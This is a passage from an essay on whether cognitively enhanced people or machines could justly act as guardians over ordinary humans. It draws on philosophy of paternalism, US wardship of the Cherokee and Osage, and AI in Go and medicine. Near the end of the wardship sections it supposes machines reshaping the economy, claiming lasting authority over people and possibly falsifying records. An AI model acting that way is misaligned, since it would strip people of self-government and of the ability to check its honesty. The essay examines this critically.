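Most people already act on the first two steps when they deal with someone who has an intellectual disability. Wikler wonders whether they have any real objection to the conclusion, or whether the shoes "just hurt because they would be on our feet". Hanson treats the case as a test for paternalists. Anyone who believes a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives should be willing to be ruled by someone whose mind is better than theirs. Anyone unwilling has to find a faulty step or admit that the present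 treatment of people with disabilities is also doubtful.

The third step is a prediction, and it depends on how many people are enhanced. If only one person in fifty were, most banks and clinics would still need ordinary customers and daily life might hardly change, although even a small group could make it harder if it designed the financial system. Measuring competence with a single score also exaggerates the problem. Someone who could not follow an insurance contract written for the enhanced might still choose her friends, work and meals well. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses the vocabulary of its day, criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship gives people more freedom without sacrificing the protection they need. Wikler similarly says that humane regimes leave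 people as much free choice as their safety allows, so his conclusion is milder than a general loss of liberty. But how much choice ordinary people kept would depend on how much of life the enhanced had made too difficult for them.

### Less able, or not able enough

In *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* (2023), Michael Gentzel answers Wikler from within classical liberalism, which gives individuals wide protection against interference by the state and by one another. Classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but Gentzel argues that this does not justify enhanced people in restricting the liberties of people with normal abilities.

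This seems right as long as daily life is no harder than before, because a person can be less able than her neighbours and still competent. Once daily life requires 150, however, the enhanced can say that ordinary people have become incompetent, not just less able than others, and that liberalism permits paternalism towards the incompetent. To resist this argument, a liberal needs a threshold for competence that doesn't rise as life gets harder.

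Liberals could defend a fixed threshold by saying that the right to decide rests on capacities that don't depend on a person's surroundings, such as having values, understanding reasons and taking responsibility for one's actions. English law comes fairly close to this, since it takes a decision away only from someone whose mind or brain is impaired. But a fixed threshold can leave people with a right that does them little good. Suppose one of twenty pension contracts will ruin the buyer, and nobody who scores 100 can tell which. If the threshold stays at 60, an ordinary woman may choose for herself, but she has a one in twenty chance of ruin. If it rises to 150, an enhanced guardian picks a safe contract for her and she has no say. Both results are unattractive, and the problem seems to be the contracts more than the threshold.

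What counts as an impairment may also change. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, notes that many people see a great moral difference between raising someone's abilities to the norm, which they regard as therapy, and raising them beyond it. If the norm means whatever is usual, it would rise once most people were enhanced. Someone who scores 100 on today's IQ tests would then fall far below it, and a doctor might in good faith diagnose an ordinary mind as disabled. A law that requires a finding of impairment would protect ordinary people only if doctors kept comparing them with people as they were before enhancement.

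McMahan is mainly concerned with a different threshold, the level of mental capacity, if there is one, at which a being becomes inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice it for someone else's benefit. He distrusts thresholds that fall exactly where people would like them to. It would be "highly serendipitous", he writes, if one neatly separated conscious fetuses from most adults with radical cognitive limitations. Similar suspicion is reasonable about the threshold for competence, which ordinary adults place somewhat below their own level. Enhanced adults might be equally confident in placing it somewhat below theirs. Wikler's argument is only about who decides, however, so a person who may not choose her own pension does not thereby become someone whom others may sacrifice.

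Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, states more exactly when paternalism may be justified. Interference is sometimes permissible if the person falls below some level of competence and the interference would avoid sufficiently serious mistakes. Estlund calls this the competence gap proviso, but warns that a gap in competence alone is probably not enough. Nobody may take over a quite competent person's choices just because they are even better at choosing.

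Both conditions can be written down. Let *a* be the person's ability and *t* the threshold. Let *h* be the harm that interference would prevent, and *m* the least amount of harm that would justify it. Interference can be permissible only if

*a* < *t* and *h* ≥ *m*.

A better guardian prevents more mistakes, so enhancing the guardian raises *h*. It doesn't change an ordinary woman's score, *a*, or the threshold, *t*, so if her score is above the threshold, she stays protected from guardianship however capable the guardian becomes. This supports Gentzel. But suppose the guardian's enhanced friends redesign daily life so that her mistakes harm her more. Then *h* rises again, and if the threshold depends on what daily life requires, *t* rises above *a*. The enhanced would then meet both conditions for taking charge of her, even though she had done nothing differently.

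### Shut out of politics

The cognitively enhanced would have redesigned what the philosopher Allen Buchanan calls the dominant cooperative scheme. This is the main set of arrangements for work, law and politics, and a person must be able to take part in it to count as able. Whether someone is able therefore depends partly on the scheme. A man who cannot learn to read is at no disadvantage in a society without writing, but he is at a serious disadvantage where contracts, road signs and ballot papers are written.

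In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) considers how a new scheme might exclude people from politics, and lists five ways some people's enhancement might harm others. Four are fairly familiar: enhanced soldiers might kill more efficiently, enhanced students might beat their classmates in exams, enhancement by some people might pressure the rest to follow, and it might weaken the sympathy that keeps people from hurting each other. The fifth is stranger because it concerns what other people are morally allowed to do to the unenhanced.

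Douglas points out that adults are usually thought to have a right to set up political institutions that exclude children and that some adults with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. Beings who could coordinate with one another in far more sophisticated ways than ordinary adults might be thought to have the same right, even if ordinary adults could then no longer take part effectively. On this view, excluding ordinary adults would become permissible once such beings existed, although it would have been wrong before. Ordinary people would lose some of their moral protection, which might itself be a harm even if the new beings never excluded them. Douglas presents this as a view people might hold and does not commit himself to it.

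The comparison with children is weak because children are excluded for only some years, so over a lifetime each person gets roughly the same treatment. An unenhanced adult would be excluded permanently. Adults with severe cognitive disabilities are a closer parallel, but it is questionable whether they should be excluded. Ordinary adults would also already be members of the system being replaced, and expelling members by raising the standard is different from setting a standard for newcomers.

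Estlund explains, however, that ordinary people have a weaker claim to vote without interference than to run their own lives. A woman who chooses a bad pension mostly harms herself, but a vote helps to make laws that bind everyone. People in a democracy are still subject to each other's power. At best that power is symmetrical, so that each person has the same legal power over others as they have over that person. Estlund asks whether people would still have a right to this symmetry if they differed greatly in competence, or whether epistocracy might then be justified, which he defines as a political system with an unusually high competence threshold for voting. Practically everyone accepts some threshold, because they deny the vote to small children. In terms of the scores, a democrat has to explain why the threshold should be 60 and not 150.

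Estlund does not say that this is impossible. He argues instead that an unequal distribution of power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable ("qualified") point of view, and that rule by the educated would fail this test. The educated might be wiser on average, but people can reasonably suspect that they come disproportionately from certain parts of society and that this impairs their judgement. The same suspicion would apply to enhanced people if enhancement were expensive. An ordinary voter could accept that enhanced people reason better and still doubt that they would use that ability on her behalf.

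That answer works best when the enhanced voters are only moderately cleverer than the others and mostly rich. If a lottery decided who was enhanced, and their laws were plainly more just, there would be less reason for the suspicion. Estlund accepts that his view faces this difficulty. He asks why it should matter so much that everyone can accept the justification, when some people are mistaken and much better laws are available. He finds similar difficulties in other defences of political equality and concludes that democrats need an answer, but he doesn't supply a final one.

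He does show why everyday paternalism is a poor precedent for rule by the enhanced. A helmet law interferes with riders' choices to protect them, but in a democracy it binds clever and slow riders alike, and both may vote to repeal it. If the enhanced made laws for ordinary people alone, ordinary people would have less power over those laws and be more subject to them. Someone can therefore accept the helmet law and consistently reject laws of this kind.

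People who lost the vote could still choose their own doctors, and people whose guardians manage their pensions could still vote. But the vote protects the other liberties, because voters can oppose a proposal to raise the threshold for managing daily life to 150. Moravec's pensioners relied on the vote for their income. People who lost it early might have no say in which other liberties they lost later.

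### Whether there is a line to hold

These replies to Wikler depend on a line between competent and incompetent people. In 1977, two years before Wikler's first paper, the philosopher Francis Schrag looked for such a line between children and adults, the most familiar case, and did not find one.

He opens with a traveller's report that describes adults and children as two classes in a society called the Namuh ("human" spelled backwards). The adults rule the children, make all the important choices for them and sometimes inflict pain on them. The rulers explain that they do this out of love and set their subjects free once they are ready, although the traveller saw this happen only once in two months. Any liberal would condemn a society described this way.

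Schrag then asks what difference between children and adults could justify this. It would have to be fairly abrupt, relevant to running one's own life, and complete at around the usual age of majority. Walking and talking are relevant, but children have mastered both by about six. Puberty comes nearer the right age, but it is hard to see why being able to reproduce should entitle anyone to manage money. Ordinary rationality is relevant, but it grows so gradually that one could just as well draw the line at eleven or thirty-one. The psychologist Jean Piaget gave a more exact account, in which adolescents acquire a definite set of logical operations, such as those needed to work out what affects the swing of a pendulum. But some people can perform these operations and still not act sensibly, others get by very well without them, and many adults may never acquire them. Earning a living is no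 better a test, because a child model might pass and a sick adult might fail.

The usual reason for ruling children is that they would fare badly on their own. Schrag saw that if adults differ from children only in degree, this reason might one day apply to adults too. As civilisation grew more complex, most adults might become as poorly equipped to cope with it as children are now, and people with more foresight could justify restraining them in the same way. Schrag was imagining relative decline, but he did not imagine a technology causing it.

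He nevertheless recommends keeping a firm age line, perhaps at fourteen or fifteen, and treating everyone above it as free. He considers benevolent rule over adults a bad gamble because most adults judge their own interests fairly well. Even if they did not, it would be hard to find guardians who stayed kind, since guardians would lack the natural sympathy that usually restrains parents. Past experience suggests that they would exploit their wards, who would lose both freedom and happiness.

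This argument depends on how well an ordinary person can live independently. Suppose, for illustration, that her life is worth 60 to her if she runs it herself, 90 under a kind guardian and 10 under an exploitative one. If *p* is the probability that the guardian is kind, guardianship is worth 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 80*p*, on average. That is more than 60 only if *p* is greater than 0.625, and Schrag would presumably say that it is not. But if daily life becomes so hard that she can achieve only 20 on her own, a guardian is worth having whenever *p* is greater than 0.125. An enhanced majority could therefore make guardianship the better gamble just by making independent life worse, without becoming any more trustworthy.

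The figures leave out the value of freedom for its own sake, and the risk that people who hand over power may not get it back. Both considerations favour Schrag's position. His point about sympathy is less certain here than in the cases he had in mind. If parents could buy enhancements for their children, many enhanced people would have ordinary parents, and might feel for them what children generally feel for their parents. This might last for one generation. In a later century, the enhanced would deal mostly with ordinary people from other families, and might by then be too different to sympathise with them, as Douglas suggests.

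Den Hartogh (2015) raises a different doubt about the line in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* The abilities people need to make decisions come in degrees, so anyone who picks one degree as sufficient has to explain why. If the only thing at stake were a person's interest in running her own life, she should qualify as competent as soon as she could tell the options apart and choose one, because she would already be in control of the choice. In practice, doctors and courts require more. Den Hartogh's explanation is that they also care about her welfare, which some decisions put at much greater risk than others.

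He would therefore drop the single threshold and weigh several things in each case: how well the person can decide, how much harm she risks, how closely the choice reflects the values she has lived by, and how intrusive it would be to overrule her. Intrusions range from making someone wear a moped helmet to locking her up or medicating her by force. This approach gives fairly sensible results for an ordinary woman among the enhanced. The enhanced could make her wait a fortnight before signing a dangerous contract, but they could not choose her religion or her husband, because these matter deeply to her and interfering with them would be a grave intrusion.

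But on this view, no level of ability guarantees that others will leave a person alone. Den Hartogh considers a simple rule, under which people have authority once there is more reason to rely on their judgement of their own interests than on anyone else's. Because the rule is comparative, a woman who scores 100 might never satisfy it against a guardian who scores 300. He thinks the rule is incomplete, because overruling people also damages their self-respect, their trust in those who look after them and their standing as equals. Unenhanced people living among the enhanced would often have to defend their authority by appealing to these harms alone, since they could not also say, as ordinary adults now can, that they know their own interests best.

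Other philosophers disagree about whether the standard should vary. Roberts (2018) argues that people gain a right to non-interference by showing enough competence, and that riskier decisions require more. DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, rejects such a sliding scale. Wikler's example gives DeMarco some support, because a sliding scale makes a person's rights depend on dangers that other people can create. If the enhanced made an everyday purchase ten times as risky, they would also raise the level of competence an ordinary person needed to make it without interference.

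Den Hartogh concedes that human fallibility is the best argument for a simple threshold, at least in law. People who claim to know someone's real interests are often mistaken, and easily slip from helping her live by her own values into imposing theirs. The enhanced would presumably make fewer mistakes about which drug works or which investment fails. It is less clear that they would know better what an ordinary person cares about, especially if their own lives had become very different, and being cleverer would not make them more honest. So the argument for a simple threshold in law would weaken for technical decisions but stay fairly strong for personal ones.

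### Who made daily life harder

Den Hartogh discusses John Stuart Mill's classic example of justified interference, in which a man is about to step onto a bridge that is going to collapse. A bystander who knows this may stop him long enough to warn him. Suppose the bystander and his friends had replaced a sound bridge the week before with one that only they can cross safely. The bystander should still stop the man, but he and his friends also owe the man a safe way across. Offering to decide where he may walk from now on would not release them from that obligation.

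Wikler overlooks this obligation in his second step, that a majority may arrange society to suit its own abilities. He is probably right that nobody has a natural right to forbid every arrangement that puts less talented people at a disadvantage, since any arrangement suits some people better than others. Writing made life harder for people who could not read, yet Douglas expects many of us to say that our ancestors had decisive reasons to develop it. Enhancement might also benefit the unenhanced, by lowering prices, speeding up science and helping to deal with pandemics. These are reasons to let the enhanced change the scheme, but they do not show that the enhanced may leave everyone else to choose between ruin and guardianship. Societies that came to depend on writing also built schools, and officials still read forms aloud to people who need it.

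Streiffer reports the opposing complaint that ordinary people would unfairly burden the more intelligent by insisting on their right to self-determination. Whether the burden is unfair depends on its size. Imagine a society of 900 enhanced people and 100 ordinary ones. If a more complicated scheme gives each enhanced person a benefit of 10 and each ordinary person a loss of 40, the gains total 9,000 and the losses 4,000. The enhanced could spend 4,000 on simpler contracts and patient advisers, enough to make up for the losses if the money is well spent, and still be 5,000 better off. If each enhanced person gains only 3, their total gain of 2,700 is smaller than the 4,000 loss they impose, so they have no good grounds for complaining of an unfair burden.

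The complaint has some force when accommodation is very expensive. If it cost 95 for each of the 100 ordinary people, the total would be 9,500, more than the enhanced had gained. Wikler's conclusion might then hold for some decisions. But the enhanced would have to show that no cheaper accommodation was available, and this comparison assumes that money can make up for the loss of self-government, which many people would deny.

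The enhanced might instead reply that ordinary people had agreed to the change. Den Hartogh adopts the philosopher Mark Wicclair's principle that a patient who is not competent to refuse a treatment is not competent to accept it either, because she lacks authority over the choice as a whole. By the same reasoning, ordinary people who understood the new scheme well enough to agree to it could also have refused it. If they did not understand it, their agreement does not justify it. The principle therefore bars an enhanced majority from accepting ordinary people's consent whenever they say yes but questioning their competence whenever they say no. It still allows people to agree competently in advance to arrangements that they will later be unable to follow, much as someone may appoint an attorney while she is well.

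The enhanced could also offer to enhance everyone else. *Autonomy and Enhancement* (Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) argues that improving people's reasoning could make them more autonomous, since many accounts of autonomy include the ability to reason. Douglas imagines a minority whom a racist government kept out of school as children and who can no longer catch up through lessons alone. A later government gives them lessons and a drug that helps them learn, which plausibly helps correct the injustice. An enhanced majority that had made ordinary people incompetent would have a comparable reason to share its enhancements with them.

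Some people would refuse enhancement. If it were safe and free, they would have less reason to complain than people who were never offered it, but they would still have some, because their lives worked until others changed the conditions. Douglas describes the pressure to enhance oneself just to keep one's position as arguably a soft form of coercion. It would be odd to treat someone who resisted that pressure as having agreed to a guardian.

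Ordinary people might instead live in towns where daily life still required only 60, under laws they could follow and change, much as Wikler's newcomers to the city could go back to the farm. They would have more freedom there than under a guardian. But such a town would need land, and neighbours who respected its borders even when they wanted something inside them. The American government's dealings with Native nations are not encouraging on that point.

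If those who make life harder for others must first offer them simpler arrangements, explanations or a chance to catch up, ordinary people cannot claim this help only for themselves. The present majority has made city life too hard for some people with intellectual disabilities, and owes them the same help before putting them under guardianship. Wikler's remark about the shoes is a fair criticism of anyone who would object if the enhanced withheld this help but does not object when the present majority does. To be consistent, an objector has to accept the burden of providing plainer contracts and more patient officials now.

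In practice it may be impossible to say who made life harder. Cities became complicated through millions of separate decisions, and most of the people making them didn't mean to exclude anyone. But the duty to help need not depend on blame. People who gain from a complicated system can reasonably be asked to pay for the help others need to live under it.

A daughter who takes over her mother's finances usually did not cause the dementia, so she has nothing to undo before she steps in. If machines rebuilt the economy until people could no longer follow it, however, they or the companies that ran them would have caused the incapacity they offered to manage. The machines might have to make some decisions in an emergency, but before claiming any lasting authority they would owe people the simplest arrangements that still worked. As long as such arrangements were possible, a person who scored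 100 would not need a guardian.

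## Native American nations treated as wards

Wikler's argument concerns a majority that really has become cleverer than everyone else. The United States government merely assumed it was superior to Native American nations, but it used similar reasoning to treat them as its wards. A ward is someone, usually a child, whose affairs a guardian legally manages. Much later, the government gave up much of its control over the nations but kept its duty to protect them.

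### The Cherokee in 1831

From December 1828, Georgia passed laws to take over the Cherokee land inside its borders. These annulled the Cherokee Nation's own laws and stopped most Cherokees from testifying in cases that involved a white person. Further laws in 1830 provided for surveying the land, distributing it to Georgians by lottery, and seizing its gold mines. The principal chief, John Ross, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop the state. The Constitution allowed a foreign state to bring such a case directly to the Court, so in *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831) the judges had to decide whether the Cherokee Nation counted as a foreign state.

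In Cherokee Nation v. Georgia (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Cherokee Nation was not a foreign state. The Native nations lived within territory that the United States claimed and had accepted its protection by treaty. He called them "domestic dependent nations" whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He wrote that they relied on the government's kindness and power and addressed the president as their great father. This reverses the roles in elder care, because it makes the newcomers the parent and the oldest inhabitants the children.

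Marshall compared the Cherokee to a ward even though, by his account, most of the judges agreed with their lawyers that they were a distinct political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". By contrast, a court that appoints a guardian for a woman with dementia must first find that she cannot decide for herself. An ordinary ward can also ask a court to remove a guardian who robs her, but the Cherokee could not bring their case, partly because they were dependent. Marshall wrote that if they had suffered wrongs, "this is not the tribunal which can redress the past".

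The Cherokee had plenty of evidence that they could govern themselves. Around 1810 Sequoyah, a Cherokee, began inventing written signs for the syllables of their language, and the Nation officially adopted his system in 1825. According to Western Carolina University, literacy among the Cherokee soon passed that of their white neighbours. By the mid-1830s more than half of Cherokee households had someone who could read Cherokee. In 1828 the Nation began publishing the first Native American newspaper in the United States, which printed English and Cherokee in adjacent columns, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Phoenix*.

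That February the Cherokee Phoenix printed the constitution the Nation had adopted the year before. It divided the government into a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. Every two years, voters in eight districts elected sixteen members to one chamber of the legislature and twenty-four to the other. The land belonged to the whole Nation, and no citizen could sell a farm or building on it to the United States or to any state. The constitution also created eight lower courts and a supreme court. According to Georgia Public Broadcasting, the courthouse in the capital heard more than 250 cases, mostly civil.

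The same constitution denied the vote to women and people of African descent, and some Cherokees owned slaves. Georgia also denied these groups the vote and allowed slavery, so neither fact can explain why one government needed a guardian and the other did not.

The Cherokee case doesn't exactly fit either kind of decline. The Cherokee had lost land and power in absolute terms. Marshall described a people "once numerous, powerful, and truly independent" that had given up its territory treaty by treaty. But their ability to govern a modern state had grown. If the guardianship had depended on ability, as a parent's authority over a child is supposed to, it should have been ending.

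### A guardian with something to gain

Justice William Johnson agreed with the result but gave his own reasons. He doubted that the word "state" suited peoples "so low in the grade of organized society" as he thought most Native nations were. He made an exception for the Cherokee, whose new government he counted among the most approved forms of government, but he went on to explain why its success was unwelcome.

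In Johnson's view, the treaties had left the Cherokee with hunting grounds, which only the surrounding state could acquire once the Cherokee gave them up. Hunters would move on when the game ran out, and Georgia would get the land without taking it by force, but farmers would stay, become attached to the soil and have more children. Each step toward farming therefore reduced the value of Georgia's claim, and the shift would "ultimately" destroy it. The federal government had been paying for schools and encouraging agriculture, and Johnson thought the officials responsible had probably overlooked this consequence.

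Parents are usually glad when a child no longer needs supervision. But if a guardian will get his ward's house when she fails to look after it, he has a reason to hope she fails, and to say she is failing even when she isn't. Georgia's legislators were in roughly that position when they annulled the laws of a functioning Cherokee government.

### Mill's exception for "backward" societies

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the most famous defence of individual liberty, allows this sort of rule. Mill argues that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. But he exempts children and "backward states of society", whose people he regards as not yet of age. He thinks despotism over "barbarians" is legitimate if it aims to improve them and succeeds. Mill had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which governed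 much of India on similar grounds.

Mill's exception applies a threshold view of competence to whole societies. Under it, compulsion for people's own good must stop as soon as they can be "guided to their own improvement by conviction or persuasion". The Cherokee had passed this threshold by any reasonable account. They had changed their laws through elected assemblies, printed their arguments in a newspaper and taken their grievance to court. Georgia, meanwhile, hanged a Cherokee prisoner in defiance of the Supreme Court's order to review his case. Georgia's laws would also have failed Mill's other conditions, because they aimed to acquire land and did not improve anyone.

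Read literally, Mill's exception may cover no society, since people everywhere argue with one another and sometimes change what they do as a result. In practice, rulers have been able to apply it much more broadly, because Mill does not say who decides whether a people has reached the threshold. If the ruler decides, he can always conclude that his subjects are not ready yet.

Mill's own account of good judgement shows the problem with leaving judgement to the ruler. He argues later in the book that people's judgement deserves trust only when "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand", by which he means open criticism. A despot whose subjects owe him "implicit obedience" has shut out the critics who know most about the effects of his rule. Mill could reply that critics in the despot's own country may still correct him, but they learn about his mistakes late and at second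 hand, and often profit from his rule.

### The Osage and their guardians

The Cherokee had land that Georgians wanted, and the Osage, in what is now Oklahoma, had oil. The oil made the Osage rich, but their wealth did not protect them from their guardians. When they divided their reservation among the members in 1906, they kept the minerals in common, and each of 2,229 members received a headright, an equal share of the mineral income. In 1925 a headright paid an average of about $3,350 a quarter, or $13,400 a year, several times an ordinary American worker's wage.

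An Osage adult could petition the Secretary of the Interior for a certificate of competency, who could grant it if satisfied that she could manage her own business. She therefore counted as incompetent until an official decided otherwise, whereas English law now presumes that adults are competent until someone shows that they are not. Under a March 1921 act (U.S. Congress, 1921), adults with a certificate received their full share each quarter, while the government paid the others $1,000 a quarter and invested the rest for them in bonds or bank deposits. At the 1925 average, a woman with one headright and no certificate would have had the use of about 30 per cent of her income. If she had a legal guardian, her money went to him.

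County courts in Oklahoma appointed the guardians, as the U.S. Supreme Court recorded in *Work v. United States ex Rel. Lynn* (1924), and the Act directed their wards' income to them. The Act did not order guardians for people of a particular ancestry, though popular accounts often suggest it did. Ancestry did affect who could sell land. The Act lifted all restrictions on sale for adults "of less than one-half Indian blood". Other adults needed a certificate of competency to sell freely, and it covered only their surplus land, not their homesteads. Ancestry is no evidence of whether someone can read a contract, and it never changes, so nobody could qualify for the wider exemption by learning.

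Another Act approved on the same day dealt with the Quapaw, a smaller nation in Oklahoma. The Secretary could lift the restrictions on a Quapaw owner's land after finding him "as competent as the average white man" to run his business affairs. The statute took the comparative view of competence, with another group's average as the standard. White men didn't need the Secretary's permission to sell their land, although half of them would have failed the same test if their abilities were spread evenly around the average.

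A defender of these laws could point out that swindlers were a real danger. In one annual report, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs complained of "white schemers" who helped people get unrestricted title in order to cheat them out of the land. Other owners sold cheaply, bought a car and had nothing left within months. The Commissioner wanted a check on both the schemers and the owners who were competent but lacked the disposition to use their competence properly. Fraud is a separate problem, which the law can deal with by punishing the swindler and cancelling the sale. An owner who understands what she is doing and wastes her money has made an unwise choice of the kind white Oklahomans were free to make.

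The guardians were a worse danger than the car dealers. Some county judges used wealthy wards to reward friends who had supported them in elections. The Interior Department also read the 1921 Act as letting guardians receive all of a ward's income, not just $1,000 a quarter, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1924. The next year Congress ordered guardians to return any money they still held from payments above $4,000 a year for each adult and $2,000 for each child. It also required the Secretary's approval before a court could appoint a guardian for an Osage who had no certificate or was of half or more Indian blood.

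By then much of the money was gone. The journalist Vincent Schilling cites a 1924 study by the Indian Rights Association, an advocacy group founded by non-Indians, which estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million, about what 600 headrights paid in all of 1925. The figure is uncertain because the guardians who stole the money also kept the accounts. In 1924 the Interior Department charged two dozen guardians with corruption, but none of the cases went to trial. Outsiders could not buy a headright but could inherit one, and during the 1920s some murdered Osages, including relatives by marriage, to inherit theirs.

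One ward, Myron Bangs Jr., did manage to investigate his guardian's dealings. He paid for a private audit of his accounts and sent the results to the government, which in 1941 sued three brothers who had together been guardians to at least ten Osages. A podcast by BNN Bloomberg reconstructs the case from his papers, since the official guardianship records are sealed in the county courthouse.

A ward may be richer than her guardian, but if he controls her income, she may need his consent to hire a lawyer to challenge him. Moravec expected the vote to protect his pensioners, but it did little for the Osage because there were too few of them to win elections in Oklahoma or to Congress. The same 1921 Act that made them citizens also said that citizenship would not affect federal control over their property.

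The federal government has since paid for some of its own failures. According to the Interior Department's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement* (2011), the Osage sued in 1999 and 2000 over the government's handling of the tribe's funds and mineral wealth, and settled after twelve years and two trials. The settlement did not deal with the guardians county courts appointed in the 1920s. By the time of the settlement, about 30 per cent of the headrights had passed to non-Indian holders, who shared in the payment. The department's *Secretary Salazar and Attorney General Holder Announce $1 Billion Settlement* (2012) reported similar agreements with 41 tribes.

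### Protection without control

A year after comparing the nations to wards, Marshall described their dependence quite differently. Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living among the Cherokee without the state's permission. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The state could point to a treaty that gave Congress the right of "managing all their affairs". Marshall read the phrase as a rule about trade, because it was not credible that the Cherokee had surrendered their self-government in a few words "slipped into an article" on another subject. (Mill denied that a person could validly sell himself into slavery, and a nation that signs itself into permanent pupilage raises a similar doubt.)

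Marshall drew on the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Justice Smith Thompson had quoted in his dissent the year before. Vattel held that a weak state could put itself under the protection of a stronger one and remain a state, provided that it kept the right to govern itself. Several small European states had done so. A protected ally is in a very different position from a ward, even if both depend on someone else for protection.

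Georgia pardoned and released Worcester in January 1833, but it did not give up the land. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west, and thousands died. The courts later took the opposite view of protection. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court reasoned that the nations were weak, largely because of how the federal government had treated them, and that their weakness gave the government a duty to protect them and, with that duty, power over them.

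The last step does not follow. A son who pays for his mother's home help has taken on a duty, but that duty does not entitle him to decide when she goes to bed. The government's duty, which lawyers call the federal trust responsibility, is broadly to protect the nations and to act for their benefit when it manages their land and money. Whether the government must also run their schools and clinics is a separate question.

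From 1953, Congress for a time pursued a policy called termination, which ended both federal control and federal protection for a number of tribes. People who wanted to be free of a guardian found that they could lose its help too. The Menominee of Wisconsin, for example, lost their hospital and had to sell land, and Congress restored their status in 1973.

The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 separated federal support from federal control. A tribe may ask to take over a programme that a federal agency runs for it, such as a school, a clinic or a police force. The agency must then sign a contract and hand over the money it would have spent itself, unless it has one of a few permitted grounds for refusing, such as that the service would be unsatisfactory. Later amendments put the burden of proof on the agency. Tribes do not have to take over any programme, and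 may hand back those they do. The Act states that it does not end the federal trust responsibility.

| Arrangement | Does the federal government owe protection? | Who runs the nation's affairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Wardship | Yes | Mostly federal officials |
| Termination, from 1953 | No | The members, largely under state law |
| Self-determination, from 1975 | Yes | The nation, as far as it chooses |

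According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court revived Marshall's 1832 view in the later twentieth century, and it became Native American nations' strongest legal defense against encroachment by the states.

The separation is incomplete. Congress still sets the budget, and federal agencies have underpaid tribes for the cost of running programmes. The Cherokee Nation sued over this and won in the Supreme Court in 2005. Federal officials also went on managing much of the nations' land and money, and where they kept control of the money, mismanagement continued. Before the final settlement, the Osage won about $331 million in court on claims that ran from 1972 to 2000, mostly after the Act.

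Even so, the 1975 Act is good evidence that a duty to protect people does not depend on having authority over them. If machines ever owed humanity support, they could provide it the same way, by paying for the services people chose to run themselves and running the rest when asked.

### If the comparison were true

Someone might object that wardship failed because the guardians were not in fact superior, and that truly superior guardians would have done better. Marshall credited his countrymen with "superior policy", arts and arms, but better weapons did not make them better judges of how the Cherokee should live. The United States also imposed much of the nations' dependence by force, and created many of the needs that it then offered to meet. None of this has to be true of machines, which might really know more than people about medicine, farming and finance, and might have taken nothing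 from them.

The objection is partly right. If the comparison were true, people could no longer complain that their guardian was ignorant, and a guardian with no use for their property would have less reason to steal it. But the case for tribal administration never required a tribe to run its clinic better than federal doctors would. The clinic treats the tribe's own members, who have to live with the results. If a machine would save many lives by running the clinic better, people would have a strong reason to let it. They would keep their authority as long as they could take the clinic back, just as tribes keep theirs when they leave a programme with a federal agency.

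It would also be hard for people to find out whether the comparison was true. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a nation cannot govern itself. An honest assessor reports that a nation is unable to govern itself in 90 per cent of the cases where this is true and 10 per cent of the cases where it is false. After such a report, the chance that the nation cannot govern itself is 50 per cent. A much cleverer honest assessor, with figures of 99 and 1 per cent, would raise it to about 92 per cent. But an assessor who wants the nation's land might report inability in 95 per cent of the true cases and 90 per cent of the false ones. His report would raise the chance only to about 10.5 per cent, so it is almost no evidence, however clever he is.

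People would therefore have to know whether a machine was honest before they could learn much from its opinion of them. The Cherokee and the Osage had some help judging their guardians' honesty from outsiders roughly as able as the guardians, such as Thompson and the auditor Bangs hired. If machines had overtaken everyone, no human outsider could judge whether the machines' reasoning was better.

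Some checks require less ability. An Osage ward did not have to understand the oil business to ask how much her headright had paid and how much of it had reached her. The 2011 settlement gives the Osage regular statements of account and annual audit information to help them make such checks. A machine able to manage an economy could presumably also falsify a statement, so people would need records that it did not keep. They could also ask whether the machine, or the company that owned it, gained anything by finding them incompetent, and they could try running a school or a town for some years to see how well they did.

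## Go players and doctors working beside better machines

A tribe that has left its clinic with a federal agency can take it back, but people who left a clinic to a machine could take it back only while some of them still knew how to run one. If they forgot how, their relative decline would have become absolute, and they would resemble an elderly parent more than they did when the machine first overtook them.

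Some people already work beside machines that do part of their job better than they can. Professional Go players have improved since machines surpassed them. Doctors who look for growths in the bowel may have become worse at finding them unaided. In several experiments, people did worse after a period of AI help than people who never had any.

### Go since 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares how professionals played before and after these programs appeared. It uses KataGo, a superhuman program, to judge more than 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021, all from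 the first sixty moves of a game.

For each position, KataGo chose the best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the professional actually played. The professional's score is 100 minus the gap between the two estimates. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the professional scores 97. Scores hardly rose for 66 years, even after allowing for differences between individual players, and then climbed steeply after 2016. The average gain was about 0.6 points a move. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so by KataGo's estimates a typical professional lost about 18 fewer percentage points of winning chance in that part of the game.

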